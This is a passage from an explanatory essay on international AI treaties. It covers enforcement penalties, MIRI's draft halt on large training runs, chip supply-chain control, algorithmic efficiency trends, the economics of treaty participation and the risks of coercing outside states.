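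Members could agree in advance on a series of increasingly serious responses to suspected cheating. Daley suggests closer inspection first and later suspending access to each other's markets. Gradual steps suit honest mistakes, and the European Union settles most of its cases at an early step, but they also give a cheat time to finish. Members could require a disputed training run to stop while inspectors investigate, but then a rival could interrupt an honest developer's work just by raising a doubt.

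*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes acting before any violation occurs. Governments would agree on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself, and certain kinds of development would slow or pause when those signs appeared. Wagman, who once led Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two countries can agree on catastrophes to avoid even if they agree on little else. But companies would hold most of the data about the warning signs, and a government that wanted to keep going would have good reason to dispute that the signs had appeared.

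Automatic penalties would remove the temptation to ignore cheating, but they would also punish many innocent members. Suppose one member in twenty cheats in a given year, and an alarm goes off for half of the cheats and 5 percent of the honest members. Among 400 members or licensed developers, the alarm would pick out 10 of the 20 cheats and 19 of the 380 honest ones, so about two-thirds of the penalties would be mistakes. It would be better for alarms to trigger inspections, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose. They point out that states do not demand challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector, so the decision to inspect should not depend on one government being willing to accuse another.

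If one side cheats, the other can stop observing the same rule. This needs no court or vote, and it takes away the advantage the cheat hoped for. But in Gan's model this response creates the race that the agreement was meant to prevent, and in a larger group it would endanger members that had done nothing wrong. Suspending something else, such as market access, avoids the extra danger but may not outweigh the benefit of a lead in AI.

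A more drastic idea would work even on a member that fears no penalty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes proposals in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt a violator by withholding their keys. A government might reasonably refuse to let a rival switch off its data centres during an unrelated dispute. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but assumes that it will not exist, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations, a reason that an indifferent government would not have.

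*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that would carry out a government's orders, except those that would break a designated treaty. A state could use these agents to make a promise that its own officials could not easily break. Other countries would still need to verify that the state was using them.

Finally, members could deny an accused state a veto, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections and the WTO does for trade rulings. A strong state may then refuse to join, or may join and ignore the result. A vote is most useful when it authorises members to withhold things they already control, because they can then act without the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. In an agreement between only the United States and China, neither could be outvoted. The two could let a joint technical body establish the facts and agree beforehand on what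 would count as a serious breach, but each would probably insist on deciding for itself how to respond.

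## Holding out against states that stay outside or leave

An agreement's inspections and penalties do not apply to a government that never joins, so its laboratories can keep working while everyone else's stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published an unusually detailed plan for dealing with such governments.

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team wrote the plan as a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. They believe that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction justifies a halt, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

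### The proposed halt

The draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to submit its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data, and both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run. Smaller runs would need no permission. Scher and colleagues call these numbers guesses. To leave a margin for better algorithms, they set the ceiling slightly below what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

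To make the limits enforceable, each member would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared site open to continuous monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are under their current owners, but smaller clusters might have to move. A cluster of 16 chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could not easily break the ceiling with a cluster too small to need declaring. The draft also bans research into more efficient training methods and chips, since either would let developers build more capable AI with fewer chips.

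Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the agreement, but could trade chips with each other under supervision. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although the draft's commentary suggests that members could stop this too. Members might also ban imports of outsiders' AI services. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes benefits that only members would get, including access to the coalition's computers for socially useful work, along with technical help and a smaller share of the costs for poorer countries.

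A ban on assistance would apply to people as well as governments. Nobody from a member country could fund, host, teach or publish forbidden research anywhere in the world, and a researcher who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest.

The draft permits what it calls Protective Actions against anyone, member or not, when credible evidence shows an attempt to build superintelligence. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first. After that, members could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They would have to say publicly what they were targeting and what would make them stop, and they could not use these actions to take territory or overthrow a government.

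The United States and China would govern all this through a two-member council, each with a veto. They might find this easier to accept than being outvoted, but either could then block a surprise inspection of its own data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, instead has a fifteen-member council that approves inspections by majority.

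### What outsiders could still do

MIRI argues that an agreement with partial membership can work because an outsider without advanced chips can't do much. If the coalition controls the factories, the chips and access to them over the internet, a forbidden project elsewhere will be slow and fairly easy to notice. The outsiders' existing chips will wear out or become obsolete. MIRI expects most countries with many advanced chips to join because they depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

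The same team lists many ways outsiders could still weaken the agreement. The most obvious is to build superintelligence, and a single success would defeat the agreement's purpose. Outsiders could also develop better algorithms and chips, which would reduce the size of the cluster needed for a dangerous model. Members could secretly move forbidden research to an outsider's territory. Even a harmless outsider would cost money to monitor, and few members would share that cost in the early years.

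People could also move to states outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. A country that recruited twenty of them could gain a lot.

Some of these problems would make each other worse. Companies outside the agreement would avoid the costs of compliance, so companies in undecided countries would lobby against joining. If a country with its own chips raced to build superintelligence and the others doubted they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race too. The MIRI team concludes that partial membership is workable, but says that a pause without global coverage cannot fully remove the risk.

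### How far control of chips goes

AI chipmaking depends on unusually few suppliers. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most AI chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants can make the kind that most AI chips use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the special memory that the chips need. A state outside the agreement would have to reproduce this whole supply chain, and China has made slow progress at that despite great effort.

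A coalition would therefore need Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea almost as much as it needs the two superpowers. Taiwan cannot join most treaties because few countries recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear power, under which it accepts international inspectors without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Controls on new chips don't affect those already sold. A government that expected a treaty could stockpile chips beforehand, and smugglers have already got restricted chips past American export controls. Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Even a tiny share of the world's supply might be enough for outsiders to carry out one large training run.

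The number of chips this takes is changing quickly. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, had required developers to report runs above 10²⁶, a rule that would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

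At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, about 6,400 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in six months. At the price they assume, the chips would cost roughly $200 million, excluding the building and electricity. They think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 such chips, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

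Better algorithms reduce the number further. A study by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their newer estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models from 2023 to 2025 and found a 16-fold to 60-fold fall a year. The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

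| Yearly reduction in operations needed | H100s for a six-month run, after one year | After two years | Years until 10²⁴ operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2,100 | 710 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1,100 | 180 | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | 400 | 25 | 1.7 |

Within two years at the middle rate, the necessary cluster would be hard to find, and within three, a developer could train the model without exceeding MIRI's ceiling. This is why Scher and colleagues want to ban research on algorithms as well as large training runs. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

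The faster rates are the least certain. A commenter on the 60× analysis objected that its result depends largely on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Both models used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models look better by comparison. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In small training runs, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. If better algorithms help small runs much less than large ones, an outsider with few chips will benefit less than the table implies.

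An outsider would also have to learn the better methods. Developers need chips to run the experiments that test new ideas, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A country with few chips might depend on methods that others publish, and a halt would stop members from publishing them.

The day after Kaplan's article, LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) called the figures bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but the strongest may have used more compute. Nobody knows how much superintelligence would need. Controlling chips could hold outsiders back for several years if it needs a hundred times more than today's best models, but perhaps for only a year or two if it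 needs little more.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base limits on a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss improves when algorithms do, so such a limit would not go out of date in the same way as one based on a count of operations. But loss doesn't capture abilities that a model gains in the later stage of training, and a state outside the agreement would have no reason to report it.

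### Giving countries a reason to join

If a halt made the world safer, countries that took no part would be safer too, so each country has a reason to let others halt while it continues. Economists have studied this problem mainly in environmental treaties. In the 1990s Scott Barrett showed that when the shared benefit is the only reason to join a treaty, it tends either to attract few members or to achieve little.

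Suppose each of ten countries could take a measure that costs it 3.5 and gives all ten a benefit of 1 each. If all of them take it, each ends up 6.5 better off. But once four have joined, a fifth would lose 2.5 by joining, so it stays out and still benefits from the measures the four take. The four stay in because if one left, the remaining three would each get less from the measures than their own costs them, and the treaty would collapse.

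Now suppose that each member also imposes a penalty worth 0.5 on every outsider. Joining still leaves a country 2.5 worse off before penalties are counted, but it escapes 0.5 in penalties for each existing member. Once there are six members, joining leaves a country better off, so everyone else will want to join. Getting to six is difficult because the early members lose. A minimum participation clause can solve this by having the treaty take effect only when seven countries have ratified it. No country then has to take on the treaty's obligations before the penalties are large enough to hold the group together.

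The Montreal Protocol combined all these elements. It took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the ozone-destroying chemicals, had ratified it. A year later, members stopped importing the chemicals from outsiders. From 1993 they also stopped exporting the chemicals to outsiders, and they later barred imports of outsiders' refrigerators and air conditioners that contained them. An outsider could be exempted if it proved it was meeting the limits, so the measures penalized exceeding the limits more than failing to sign.

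Members of the Montreal Protocol used money to bring in countries that thought its rules unfair. In 1990 they created a fund of $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to make their cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

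Some of this success came about because substitutes were available and several of the companies that sold the old chemicals expected to profit from the new ones. Downs and colleagues argued that the early cuts also required little of many members. Universal membership did not end cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Monitoring stations could detect the chemical in the air thousands of kilometres away, but a secret training run leaves no such trace.

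In a 2015 study of "climate clubs," William Nordhaus, another economist, tested how large the penalties would have to be to bring countries in. Members would charge an agreed minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated the choices of fifteen regions. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions by much was stable. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 percent tariff fell well short of that.

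These results agree with the enforcement school's claim that deeper commitments need heavier penalties. They also suggest that punishing others need not be costly, because a small tariff can slightly benefit the countries that impose it. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with their own tariffs, and a large economy almost certainly would.

Losing access to AI chips would hurt a country that expects to import them far more than a 10 percent tariff would. That threat could be enough to bring most of the world into an agreement. A country that makes its own chips would lose much less, and one that expected AI to make it dominant might put up with almost any tariff.

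A single outsider can also do more damage to an AI halt than to a climate agreement. If nine in ten countries cut their emissions, the world gets most of the benefit, but a halt fails if even one country builds superintelligence. Once every other country had stopped, a government that believed in the danger would have good reason to stop too, because its decision would determine whether the halt succeeded, while a government that did not believe in the danger would see the others' halt as an opportunity.

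Participation clauses have a drawback: a country whose ratification is essential can hold up the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 countries that must all ratify it, including the United States, China, India and North Korea, and thirty years later it has still not taken effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by countries that produced 55 percent of the industrialised world's emissions. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. An AI agreement would probably have to name the United States and China, and each could demand major concessions in return for ratifying.

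### Waiting for a danger sign, or starting small

A government that doubts the danger may be more willing to promise to stop if the danger becomes clear than to stop now. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty of this kind. Developers above a set level of compute would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee them and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

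A sceptical government loses little by this if it turns out to be right, so more countries might join early. But it is hard to recognise when to stop. Scholefield and colleagues report that the science of testing AI for dangerous abilities is still immature. Small changes in how testers phrase their questions can alter the results, and Britain's institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably harmless in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help an amateur make a weapon.

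One researcher they cite, Righetti, would work backwards from evidence that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with AI's help. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would instead require developers to show that a model is safe. Fewer governments would accept this requirement because it would settle doubtful cases in favour of caution.

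An experiment by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, published in 2012, shows how uncertainty about a danger threshold can undermine cooperation. Groups of ten people could put money into a common fund, and if the total fell short of a threshold, everyone suffered a large loss. When the players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. When they knew only the range in which it lay, contributions fell and nearly every group suffered the loss. The players were students playing for small sums, but governments would have the same difficulty with AI, because nobody knows where the dangerous level lies. Proposals for how much compute should bring a model under international rules range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a factor of ten thousand.

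Scher and colleagues object to waiting at all. Once a dangerous model exists, members would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who could train one. There would also be more chips to find by then. A clear danger sign might persuade some outsiders to join, but others might take it as proof that powerful AI was within reach.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, takes a milder approach. The European Union, Britain, the United States and Israel were among the first to sign. The convention requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to report on what they have done. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. Governments can choose how to apply it to private companies and need not apply it to work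 that protects national security. It does not cover defence, and it sets no limit on training and no penalties.

Any country can ask to join the convention, and most democracies would have to change little. It may still be useful as a place to agree on terms and build habits of reporting, as the first ozone convention was before the Montreal Protocol. But the ozone negotiators tightened their rules within two years. In Downs's comparison of environmental agreements, those that began with few members and strict rules achieved deeper cooperation than those that began with many members and weak rules. Members of a treaty this mild also have nothing to withhold from a country that stays out.

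### Making it hard to leave

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice and does not require it to give up the nuclear technology it acquired as a member. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it with one day left. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave after that remaining day. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea kept its weapons.

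Scher and colleagues tried to close this gap. Their draft requires a departing member to give twelve months' notice. In that time, it must put its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment under the council's control or make them permanently unusable, so a government could not use its membership to build up a chip industry and then keep it after leaving. The remaining members can still take Protective Actions against a former member that tries to build superintelligence.

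A government that has decided to race will not hand over its chips just because a treaty requires it to. The rule would still reveal its intentions, because inspectors would notice within weeks that the chips were not being moved. The other members would then have most of a year to respond, unless the government had prepared in secret or also ignored the notice period.

The draft's commentary suggests stronger measures. Some resemble the shared keys that Finke describes, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Members could also keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. But governments will think more carefully about joining an agreement that is harder to leave. Five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty openly, on six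 months' notice. If leaving had meant giving up equipment they thought they needed for their defence, some might have stayed and cheated.

### When the outsider is strong

A threat of force against an outsider is believable only if the outsider cannot do terrible damage in return. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has them, has faced sanctions but no air strikes. A coalition that threatened to bomb a Russian data centre would have to convince Moscow that it was ready to risk nuclear war.

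MIRI answers that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be as dangerous as a nuclear war, so leaders who understood this would accept the risk. That could make the coalition willing to act, but deterrence also depends on what the outsider believes. A government that thinks superintelligence is harmless or far off may assume that the others think much the same and are bluffing.

The coalition might not need force against most nuclear-armed outsiders. Apart from the United States and China, no nuclear-armed state can make advanced AI chips in large numbers, so refusing to sell chips to the others would slow their work. Cyber sabotage is also less likely than bombing to start a war, and the attacker can deny it. These methods would delay outsiders, though by less as algorithms improve.

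Coercion could also cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Under the draft, members should not treat a justified Protective Action as aggression, but a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it, and such a country would probably regard a strike on its data centres as an act of war. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before one. An outsider that expected an attack would have reason to hurry and to hide or bury its chips.

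Members would be exposed to attack as well. Scher and colleagues note that gathering chips in declared sites makes them easier to disable. The register of their locations, which the United States and China would both receive, would therefore also serve as a list of targets. Coe and Vaynman found that governments have often refused arms control for this reason.

Scher and colleagues think stating the rules openly makes misunderstanding less likely, because everyone would know in advance what would provoke a response and what would end it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance even without a treaty. If so, an agreed procedure could make such attacks rarer and more limited, but it could also make them seem more legitimate. A government that wanted to cripple a competitor's AI industry could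 claim that superintelligence was near, and few outsiders could check.

None of these tools would work well against the United States or China. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, so they would be unlikely to join a boycott of the United States. China makes some of its own chips and could retaliate against almost any trading partner. Scher and colleagues accept that both countries are essential. They estimate that an American pause without China might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by only those two countries might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

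A group that included only one of the United States and China could still achieve something. The United States and its allies could slow China by withholding chips, as they already try to do, and use the time for safety research. But they could slow their own work only by as much as they held China back without losing ground to it, and withholding chips might make China less willing to join the agreement where its membership would matter most.
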